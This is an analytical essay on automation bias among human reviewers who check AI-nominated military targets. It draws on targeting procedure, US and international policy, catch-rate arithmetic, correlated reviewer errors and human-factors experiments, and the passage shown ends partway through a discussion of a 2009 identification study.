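# Automation bias when analysts verify machine-nominated targets

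## What is the human check on a machine-nominated target supposed to do?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, in place of one's own search for evidence. Much of the early research on it concerned pilots. It now matters in war as well, because armed forces use software that proposes particular people, vehicles and buildings as targets. Such a proposal is a machine nomination. Officials who defend the practice point to a safeguard: before a strike, a person checks that the target really is what the software has labelled it. The name for this human check is verification, and its purpose is discrimination, which means striking military targets and sparing civilians. (Lawyers call the duty to do so "distinction".)

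Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, contrast decision support systems, such as nomination software, with autonomous weapons. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it finds and attacks targets with no further human input, so a false identification can kill at once. A decision support system gives its output to people, and a false identification does harm only if they act on it. The reviewer therefore has a chance to stop the software's mistake before it kills someone.

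### From sensor to approval

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a walled yard on the edge of a town. Software trained on pictures of military vehicles draws a box around a long truck in the yard and labels it a rocket launcher.

Before this nomination, people had already decided that the enemy's rocket launchers, as a class, are lawful targets, and had chosen the features the software would use to recognise one. The legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, treats both decisions as stages at which a military can and must take precautions, since a mistake in either can put civilians on a target list. If the software has learned to treat any long truck with a tarpaulin as a launcher, it will repeat the mistake in yard after yard, and an analyst who checks one truck at a time will struggle to notice the pattern.

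The analyst is the first person who can reject the nomination itself. She can go back to the raw footage, compare it with last month's images of the same site, look for intercepted communications, or ask for another flight. If a nominated truck turns out to carry water, she dismisses the detection and it goes no further.

If she accepts it, the nomination goes to the rest of the targeting cell, the team of analysts, officers and legal advisers that develops, checks and submits targets for approval. The team builds a file with the truck's exact position, its military function, and who lives on the other side of the wall. Colleagues can challenge the identification at this point. The American procedures are elaborate. The target development manual that Aftergood (2016) described in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* is 230 pages long, and in it the Joint Chiefs warn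 in bold type that carelessness can have harmful strategic consequences for the United States and its allies.

A legal adviser then reads the file and asks whether the truck is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the strike's military value. The adviser can object or ask for more evidence. A commander usually makes the decision and can approve the strike, refuse it, or send the file back.

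Even after approval, the crew has to find the truck again, and can call off the attack if the yard is now full of people. Wolf distinguishes this last task, identification, from the earlier task of classification. Classifying the truck means deciding that it belongs to a class of lawful targets, and identifying it means establishing that the truck in the crosshairs is the one the cell approved. During the Kosovo war, NATO forces hit the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade because they had mistaken it for a different building. Checking more carefully that the intended building was a lawful target would not have prevented that. Wolf observes that soldiers who meet a target face to face usually need only one of the two judgments, but both are necessary when software first lists people and later locates them. An error in either judgment can then lead to an attack on the wrong target.

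On paper, the analyst, her colleagues, the commander and the crew can each stop the strike, and the legal adviser can object to it. But the adviser and the commander work largely from the file, so their checks are not fully independent. If the file describes a launcher, they will weigh the legality and value of attacking a launcher. Whether the truck is correctly identified may depend on one analyst and whatever she consulted besides the software's box. Real targeting is also less orderly than this sequence. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the phases of the targeting cycle loop back on one another and sometimes happen simultaneously.

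### What the software leaves for the analyst to check

Software that *detects objects* works on images or other sensor data. The analyst then has to judge what the object in the data is, such as a launcher or a water truck, and a better picture will often settle the question.

Software that *scores people* uses records about them. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Lavender, an Israeli system, rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as members of armed groups. The factual basis of that report is still in dispute. An analyst can't confirm membership from a photograph, so checking such a score requires evidence of what the person actually does. That evidence may not exist, or it may be the same data the software used to compute the score.

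Software that *assembles target files* combines material from many sources into one account, and may also rank the targets or suggest a weapon. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses in every combatant command according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), does some of this work. The analyst reads the finished file and has to work out whether its facts are true and current, and whether reports that seem to agree all come from one informant. The software and the analyst can make a shared error, a mistake that comes from relying on the same faulty information, such as an old database entry that still lists a building as a barracks.

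A single product can do all three jobs. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing for talks at the United Nations, divides the tools somewhat differently, into "insight" tools that draw inferences from data and "decision-making" tools that recommend a course of action. The practical difference for the analyst is how much of the reasoning has happened before she sees anything.

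### Three ways to go wrong with advice

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish two mistakes that can follow. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice. For example, the software labels the water truck a launcher, and the analyst approves the nomination although the footage shows a man filling buckets from a tap. An *omission error* is missing something because the automation did not flag it. For instance, children cross the yard every afternoon, but the software does not mark them, and the analyst, who has stopped watching unmarked footage, leaves them out of the file.

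*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing, the rejection of automated advice that is correct. In this case the truck is a launcher, but the analyst rejects the nomination because the software was wrong last week. The usual result is a missed military target, but aversion can also lead to civilian deaths if the advice she rejects is a warning that the building next door is a clinic.

An analyst can approve a false nomination without automation bias. She may search carefully and find that all the available evidence wrongly supports the nomination. If she approves it, she makes a commission error without trusting the machine more than it deserved. This distinction matters because more scepticism would help an analyst who defers too readily but would do little for one whose evidence is bad.

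### Who relies on the check

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a summary by the department, which now calls itself the Department of War. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text.

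However, the directive is about weapons, and software that only lists targets is not obviously a weapon. The directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change". The Senate Armed Services Committee would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

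The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Under existing procedure, a human operator begins each action. The new doctrine would allow AI to start some steps while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own, and that military officials still make every decision to use force.

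The Israeli military responded to reports about Lavender in 2024 by saying that its information systems are tools for analysts, and that analysts are under orders to examine each proposed target independently. Wolf also records an Israeli argument that critics should look at the whole targeting process, and that verification in it works as it would without AI.

Other governments have agreed to something similar in general terms. Dozens of states have endorsed the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They undertake, among other things, to train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, well enough to judge the output in context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

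The United Nations talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, though delegations have also discussed automation bias among operators. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the governments' expert group, provisionally characterised such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. That wording excludes software that nominates a target and waits for approval. Human Rights Watch nonetheless saw value in the draft's emphasis on the human role in its 1 September statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that states agreed a text days later. In November they opened a path towards an international agreement, though The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer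 robots' pact* (2026) describes the United States and Russia as reluctant to accept a binding one.

An older legal duty underlies all of this. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking a military objective and not civilians or civilian objects. "Feasible" means practically possible, given humanitarian and military considerations. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but Wolf considers the rule probably part of customary law, which would bind them anyway.

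None of these formulas specifies what an analyst should look at, or for how long. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, ends with five draft procedures for units to build on, because formal doctrine does not yet include any.

### Four premises

For the check to protect civilians as these governments suppose, four things have to be true:

1. Reviewers have evidence that the machine lacked.
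2. They have time to use it.
3. They are willing to say no.
4. They therefore catch the errors that would harm civilians.

An analyst who has good evidence, enough time and the willingness to reject a nomination can still misread an image. The catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject, could also be high overall but low for the mistakes that put civilians in danger. Reviewers can easily reject a wrongly nominated water truck when the footage is clear, but would find it much harder to spot a family that moved into a former barracks last month.

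Defenders of the practice can respond to each point. Targeting cells draw on intelligence that never passed through the software and follow procedures older than it. Software that sifts thousands of hours of footage could leave analysts more time for the doubtful cases. Commanders answer for what they approve, which gives them a reason to refuse. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports or controls the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Deptula argued that the standard is met as long as commanders and operators keep appropriate judgment over the use of force. Defenders can add that people working without AI also make terrible mistakes, as they did in Belgrade, so software with human review only has to do better than they do.

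Critics doubt that the human reviewer can do what defenders expect. Human Rights Watch argues that an unreliable inference may look the same on the screen as a reliable one, so the reviewer ends up applying the law to information she cannot test, and that automation bias inclines her to accept it. It also argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. It wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Blanchard and Bruun, who are more cautious, warn that the human may become a "passive approver", and cite the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) among those who have raised humanitarian concerns about these systems. The legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey pressed the point about speed in a 2024 essay, *The 'Need for Speed'*.

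Witnesses raised similar doubts before the US Congress in September 2026, some months after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. They said that human approval may not amount to human control, because the software that recommends targets also shortens the time anyone has to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

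## How many machine errors must reviewers catch to protect civilians?

Three quantities determine how many wrong nominations get past human reviewers: the number of nominations (N), the share of them that are wrong (e) and the catch rate (c). The software produces N × e wrong nominations. Reviewers reject a share c of these and approve the rest:

*wrong approvals = N × e × (1 − c)*

The number of correct nominations that reviewers reject also matters, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but confirm no valid targets.

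In an invented example, software makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers reject 5% of the 900 good ones, leaving 855. If they catch 60% of the wrong ones, 40 slip through, and 4.5% of the 895 approvals are wrong. If they catch only 20%, 80 slip through, and 8.6% of the 935 approvals are wrong, which is barely better than the 10% error rate with no review. An official could still truthfully cite the 65 rejections in the second case as proof that analysts push back, even though 45 of them were good targets.

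Now suppose the software improves and only 5% of its nominations are wrong, but it makes 10,000 of them. Reviewers with a 20% catch rate will approve 400 of the 500 wrong ones. If they still reject 5% of the good ones, about 4.2% of approvals are wrong. That share is slightly smaller than the better team's in the first example, but the number of wrong approvals is ten times as large.

Whether this counts as progress depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the army would have attacked just as many targets without the software, a smaller share of errors means fewer wrong strikes. If the software is the reason the list is so long, the total is the better measure of the danger to civilians. Lawfare published a version of the second argument: AI can raise the number of targets an operator engages, and so magnify old sources of error. The growth in volume is real. GZERO Media (2026) relays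 an account by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, according to which the Maven system could process about 1,000 targets a day before its makers added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. (These are figures for capacity, not for strikes.)

By the same formula, reviewers must catch at least 1 − W/(N × e) of the errors to keep wrong approvals at or below W. If the software produces 500 wrong nominations, for example, they must catch at least 92% to keep wrong approvals to 40 or fewer. No single catch rate is therefore good enough in general, and a rate that was tolerable last year may be too low once the software nominates targets faster.

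Even a 92% catch rate could be too low if the 8% of errors that reviewers miss are the ones that endanger civilians. Not every wrong approval leads to a strike, and not every wrong strike hits civilians. Suppose 90 of the 100 wrong nominations in the first example are abandoned vehicles and ten are family homes. Reviewers who reject 60 of the vehicles and none of the homes would catch 60% of the errors without protecting any of the families.

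### When reviewers read the same bad record

So far the example has treated all wrong nominations as equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that half of the 100 are shared errors, which rest on an outdated record in a database that the reviewers also consult. The reviewers catch none of these 50 and 80% of the other 50, for which they have independent evidence. Their overall catch rate is therefore 40%. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* discusses an outdated record of this kind in its coverage of the school strike in Minab.

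*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, helps explain why more diligence would not fix this. An overseer's skill at spotting the cues that reveal a problem matters only if she has access to those cues. An analyst who sees only the old entry does not have that access.

Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers use the same database. If each misses 60% of wrong nominations and their misses are independent, both miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so together they catch 64%. But if they share a database, the second reviewer also catches none of the 50 stale cases. She catches 80% of the ten other errors that the first reviewer missed, which adds eight and brings the joint catch rate to 48%. Adding more reviewers who use that database cannot raise the rate above 50%.

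*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) splits the overlap between two readers' errors into a part that chance would produce and a part due to correlation. For readers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, and a correlation ρ between their misses,

*share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]*

In the stale-record example, both reviewers miss 52% of the wrong nominations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67. Correlation can have a much larger effect when each reader is accurate. In the paper's illustration, one reader errs 10% of the time and the other 5%. Both will be wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in as many as 5% if the less accurate reader also makes every error the better one makes. It is therefore hard to predict how well two reviewers will do together from their individual accuracy.

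Giving the second reviewer a different database would help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, cites Knight and Leveson's finding that human teams who worked independently still made correlated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation was that some inputs are hard for everybody. A long truck under a tarpaulin may likewise be hard for both reviewers to identify, whichever database they use.

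Nurses in hospitals often check each other's drug doses. One classic comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. The researchers doubted that this reduction of a little under a third mattered clinically. The systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* suggests why the gain might be small. Even where nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of them the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. A targeting cell differs from a hospital ward in many ways, but a legal adviser who reads a file that an analyst has already labelled "rocket launcher" is in much the same position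 as the second nurse.

### Ability and readiness to approve

Reviewers may also miss errors that their evidence would have let them catch. Their catch rate depends both on how well they can tell wrong nominations from correct ones and on how readily they reject nominations in general. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for studying how people detect the errors of AI systems.

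Suppose that each nomination leaves the analyst with some strength of evidence that the target is real. Good nominations tend to leave stronger evidence than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, since some water trucks look very like launchers. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the groups, and so measures how well she can tell targets from non-targets. The *criterion* is the strength of evidence at which she approves. If H is the share of good nominations she approves, F the share of wrong ones she approves (which is 1 − c), and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

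*sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)*

*criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

The better team in the first example approved 95% of good nominations and 40% of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.9. An analyst with that sensitivity can produce very different results on the same 1,000 nominations, depending on where she sets her criterion:

| Criterion | Wrong nominations rejected (of 100) | Good nominations rejected (of 900) | Wrong share of approvals |
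|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 242 | 1.5% |
| Middling | 60 | 45 | 4.5% |
| Lax | 20 | 3 | 8.2% |

Pressure to strike moves the analyst down the table. If her commander complains about every lost target and never asks about wrong approvals, she has reason to approve on weaker evidence. Her catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, even though her eyesight, training and sources are as good as before. The weaker team in the first example also caught 20% of the machine's errors, but it rejected 45 good nominations and its sensitivity was only 0.8. That team needs better evidence or training, while the pressured analyst needs a commander who will accept more refusals.

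Some readiness to approve is reasonable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for where someone who checks AI output should set the criterion. Applied to targets, it tells a reviewer to reject when the evidence is at least β times likelier to come from a wrong nomination than from a good one, where

*β = (share good ÷ share wrong) × (stakes of a good nomination ÷ stakes of a wrong one)*

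The stakes in each case are the benefit of deciding correctly plus the cost of deciding wrongly. A commander who treats lost targets as the main failure raises β, so the analyst needs stronger evidence before she refuses. Because of the first ratio, a reviewer should also lean towards approval when the software is usually right. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about people who work with an alert system. This leaning is automation bias only when it exceeds what the machine's accuracy warrants.

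In several experiments, the criterion shifted more or less by itself, without a significant change in sensitivity. In *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot*, participants decided whether to shoot people who might be armed. Those who were short of sleep were readier to shoot, but their ability to tell armed people from unarmed ones did not change significantly. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme, some of them with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received a recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people who worked alone, but sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. Overall accuracy was also about the same, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the shift. Judging sets of words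 is very different from reviewing drone footage, and the AI in that experiment could also recommend "no", whereas an analyst who reviews nominations sees only the cases where the software's answer was "yes".

Sensitivity and bias are less clearly separate under time pressure. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, people with four seconds to compare two faces were less sensitive than people with six, and they also leaned towards declaring a match. A hurried analyst may therefore become both worse at telling targets apart and more ready to approve them.

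### What a military would have to record

To estimate a catch rate, a military would need at least the following:

- every nomination the software made, including the rejected ones, with the software's version and settings;
- each reviewer's decision, and what she had seen before making it, including any colleague's verdict;
- the truth about a random sample of both approved and rejected nominations, established by people with evidence that the reviewers did not have;
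- the cause of each error, and whether civilians were present.

The share of machine errors that reviewers catch depends partly on the algorithm they are checking. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people who checked the matches proposed by four commercial face-recognition algorithms. In one of the three ranges of false-positive rate tested, reviewers' sensitivity and criterion both differed between two of the algorithms. A catch rate measured on one version of the software may therefore not hold for a later version.

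The hardest thing to establish is whether a nomination was correct. Experimenters know because they choose which advice is wrong, as in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), which counted commission errors among West Point cadets. In war, a bomb may destroy the evidence, and nobody has much reason to revisit a nomination that an analyst dismissed. A military could avoid these problems by inserting false nominations into an exercise. With a hundred of them, it could estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points either way, though analysts may be more careful in an exercise than in the fourth week of a war.

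The United States publishes much cruder data. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries in 2025 to three operations in Yemen, with 15 other incidents there still under assessment. It gives the date, place and type of each operation, but not how many targets were nominated, how many of those reviewers rejected, or what role, if any, AI played. It is unclear whether any other country's military has published a catch rate.

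Better American data does not seem to be coming. The Pentagon had planned a civilian harm data platform, with standardised incident reports, for October 2025. Its inspector general's office found that the Army had stopped the funding and that the platform was never delivered (DoD OIG, 2026). The office also issued an advisory on targeting practices in February 2026, but lists it as classified, with no redacted version. The Brennan Center doubts that even the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor these systems, since many are proprietary.

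The nearest public figures are separate accuracy rates for the software and for human analysts. The Military Times article *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. These rates don't establish what share of Maven's errors analysts would catch. Suppose both came from the same 100 images, so that Maven was wrong on 40 and the analysts on 16. The analysts would have been right on between 24 and 40 of the images Maven got wrong, or 60% to 100%, depending on how many of their own mistakes were on those images. This range also assumes that analysts judge an image just as well after seeing the software's identification.

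## Why do people accept wrong advice from a machine?

Analysts may well judge an image less accurately after seeing the software's label for it. Psychologists have studied such effects since the early 1990s, mostly with students in simulated cockpits and control rooms.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick while pressing a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them had only the instruments, and the other half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

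On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, while students with only the instruments missed 3%, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students obeyed it about 65% of the time. Only one student resisted all six false instructions, and nearly a quarter obeyed every one, Skitka reported in *Automation*, an account of the research for NASA.

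The 65% figure has no control group because students without the aid received no prompts. They also got about 16 of the 100 events wrong, but an ordinary mistake would seldom have matched a false instruction exactly.

The aid improved the students' overall results. Those with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it, because it helped on the 88 events where it was right. On the events where it was wrong, students did worse with the aid than without it. Comparing only the totals would miss this harm, which matters because analysts review nominations to deal with the cases where the software is wrong.

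The students followed the aid even though they believed it made mistakes. On average they estimated its reliability at about 82%, when it was really 94%. Telling analysts that the software makes mistakes may therefore do little good if they already know that.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied how well people supervise a machine. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to step in whenever the routine missed one. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or about 56% throughout. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it missed. Overall, they detected about a third of these, compared with roughly four-fifths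 in the other group.

Parasuraman and his colleagues called this "complacency". High accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because one of the steady routines missed almost half of all malfunctions. Consistency seems to have mattered too. People whose machine alternated between good and poor performance every ten minutes had a reason to keep watching it.

### Shortcuts and competing tasks

Skitka's main explanation is that following the aid saves work. "Most people will take the road of least cognitive effort," she and her colleagues wrote, as quoted in Aviation Today. An analyst who reads "rocket launcher" beside a long truck already has an answer, and looking for reasons it might be wrong takes deliberate effort. The shortcut is often a good one. If the software is right 94% of the time, an analyst who accepts its label will usually be right and will finish sooner.

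People may also accept wrong advice because they feel less responsible for the task. In questionnaires after the session, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to have made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who had relied on the aid may have explained their behaviour that way afterwards. But people often work less hard in a group than alone, and Skitka suspected that they treat a computer as another group member.

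She then tested whether a human partner would help. In a second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both partners responsible for monitoring the instruments. Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so they could not watch the instruments all the time, but few second reviewers in a targeting cell could give their full attention to checking either.

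People are more likely to rely on a machine without checking it when they have other tasks. Participants in the 1993 study detected failures very efficiently when they only had to monitor the system, whether or not the routine's reliability varied, but they missed failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel. This is sensible up to a point, since a person with several jobs should spend less time on the one that a machine does fairly well. An analyst who is still writing up the previous nomination when the next one arrives also has to decide how much time to spend checking the machine.

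### Looking without seeing

Shortcuts and competing tasks may not fully explain why analysts accept wrong advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that a military might not solve the problem just by making analysts open the evidence before they approve anything.

Researchers trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, such as a valve or a sensor, the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen students did this by themselves. The other 42 had an aid that displayed a diagnosis, and the experimenters told them to check it before ordering a repair. To check it, students had to click on particular readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds, so the computer could record which readings each student had opened.

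The aid was right until late on the second day, when it gave a wrong diagnosis and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Seven of the 18 had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who followed the aid spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and his colleagues compared this to "inattentional blindness", in which people fail to notice something in plain view.

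A second experiment, with 88 students, tested this explanation. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student had to report what the readings had been. This time 11 students followed the aid. Six had not opened everything they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. The fifth apparently knew that the readings contradicted the aid and trusted it anyway.

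Five people are too few to show how common each of these failings is, and some of the four may have taken in a reading and then forgotten it. Earlier experiments by the same Berlin group also pointed more towards skipped checks. In those, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not verified it properly. Even so, the result matters for auditing a targeting cell, because a log showing that an analyst opened the drone footage doesn't prove that she took in what was on it.

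### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People are also worse at finding things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2005 with a simulation of airport baggage screening. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose four-fold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Researchers have since found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when they are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

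An analyst who reviews nominations is looking for the software's mistakes. If 98 nominations in every 100 are correct, mistakes are about as rare as the weapons in Wolfe's harder condition. The comparison is loose, since a baggage screener looks for a kind of object and an analyst looks for a mismatch between a label and the evidence. But both give the same answer over and over and have to notice the rare case that calls for a different one.

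An early explanation for why people miss rare targets was that they shift their criterion for reporting one. If almost every bag is harmless, the searcher needs to see something very like a gun before she stops the belt. Some people may also get into the habit of pressing "no target" too quickly. More recently, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributed the misses to searchers' attention drifting when little happens. Unlike mind wandering, shifting the criterion can be a reasonable response to rare mistakes.

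These explanations call for different remedies. If haste were the main problem, slowing people down should help. Wolfe and his colleagues tried that, along with six other changes, including having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. One would expect this result if people had simply become readier to say "target". The equivalent in a targeting cell is an analyst who catches more wrong nominations but also rejects more good ones.

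The rarity of each kind of mistake may also matter. In a study of an airport-security game, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted only 27% of these ultra-rare items, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the gap may reflect practice, since players had hardly ever seen the rarest items. An analyst has the same difficulty with unusual mistakes. She may see misidentified trucks every day and become good at rejecting them, but only once in her career see a school in a former military compound nominated as a target.

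### The paradox of the accurate machine

These mechanisms imply that if engineers make the software more accurate, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. Mistakes become rarer, so reviewers have a better reason to spend their attention elsewhere.

More accurate software gives analysts fewer mistakes to learn from. Manzey and his colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a person skips part of a check, nothing bad happens, and she skips more the next time. If the software is wrong once in ten nominations, an analyst who approves everything will soon approve a bad one, though she learns from it only if somebody tells her. If it is wrong once in 50, she can go much longer before making a mistake she could learn from.

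The evidence for this loop is mixed. In the second Berlin experiment, the students' trust in the aid rose as it gave more correct diagnoses, but those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were not significantly more likely to follow the wrong one than those who had seen five. Seeing the aid fail did make a difference. About 20% of the students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with under 5% of those who had seen it fail once, at the start of the session. Those who had seen it fail also checked more thoroughly for the rest of the session. This fits the paradox in a different way, since people who use a very accurate machine are less likely to have seen it fail.

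In 2007, Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo tested the effect of reliability and found that people who monitored a more reliable system were worse at noticing when it failed.

Wrong approvals can fall even when reviewers catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes. Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones and approve the other 40. An upgrade then halves the number of wrong nominations to 50. If the catch rate falls to 20%, reviewers still approve 40 wrong nominations. If it falls only to 40%, they approve 30, even though they have become less vigilant.

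The upgrade can be wasted this way only if reviewers were already catching at least half of the mistakes. If they were catching fewer, halving the mistakes would reduce wrong approvals even if reviewers then caught none, as long as the number of nominations stayed the same.

### The effort of checking

In a 2017 review of 40 studies, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who study decision support in medicine, found automation bias in people with a single task when the machine's answer was hard to verify. Many researchers had long thought that the bias appeared only when people had several things to do at once. Checking a diagnosis is harder than watching a gauge because it can mean holding several facts in mind and working out whether they fit together. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the mental load of the decision matters more than the number of tasks.

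In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students with an aid skipped more of the necessary checks when a fault took longer to verify. They completed about 98% of the steps when two readings were enough, 93% when they needed three or four, and 91% for the hardest faults, which they could confirm only by intervening in the system and watching how it responded. The decline was small, but it was steeper among students whose aid would carry out the repair for them once they confirmed the diagnosis. Most of those students still looked at the readings but tended to leave out the interventions.

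A targeting analyst's closest equivalent to an intervention is a request for another drone flight. A flight takes more resources than a second look at the footage, but it may be the only way to find out whether a family has moved into a building. She can often check the label on a picture of a truck in seconds, but checking the score assigned to a person or a finished target file may take her far longer. If Lyell and Coiera are right, she will be most inclined to accept the software's answer when she would find it hardest to reach her own.

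### Simulated targeting

Three groups of researchers have looked at wrong advice in tasks that resemble military ones.

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published an experiment in 2007 in which eighteen people played a commander who had to decide quickly which enemy target to engage and with which friendly unit. They were given several kinds of automated help, which were right either 60% or 80% of the time. One kind only organised the information, and the others recommended a decision.

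Correct advice made people faster. Manzey and colleagues note in their summary of the study that wrong advice made decisions less accurate than they were with no help. With the more reliable aid, wrong advice did more harm when the software had recommended a decision than when it had only organised the information. With the less reliable aid, both kinds of help did harm. Nomination software usually gives a verdict along with the information, so it resembles the more harmful kind. However, the participants were choosing among enemy targets and did not have to decide whether a target was an enemy, so a mistake meant a poor use of artillery.

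Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands studied that decision in 2009. Their 24 participants used a simulated rifle with a device that sent a signal to whoever was in the sights. If the person's transponder replied, the device identified a friend, and was always right. If no reply came back, it returned "unknown". Depending on the condition, 67% or 80% of "unknown" people were enemies and the rest were friendly soldiers, so participants who treated "unknown" as "enemy" would shoot some of their own side.

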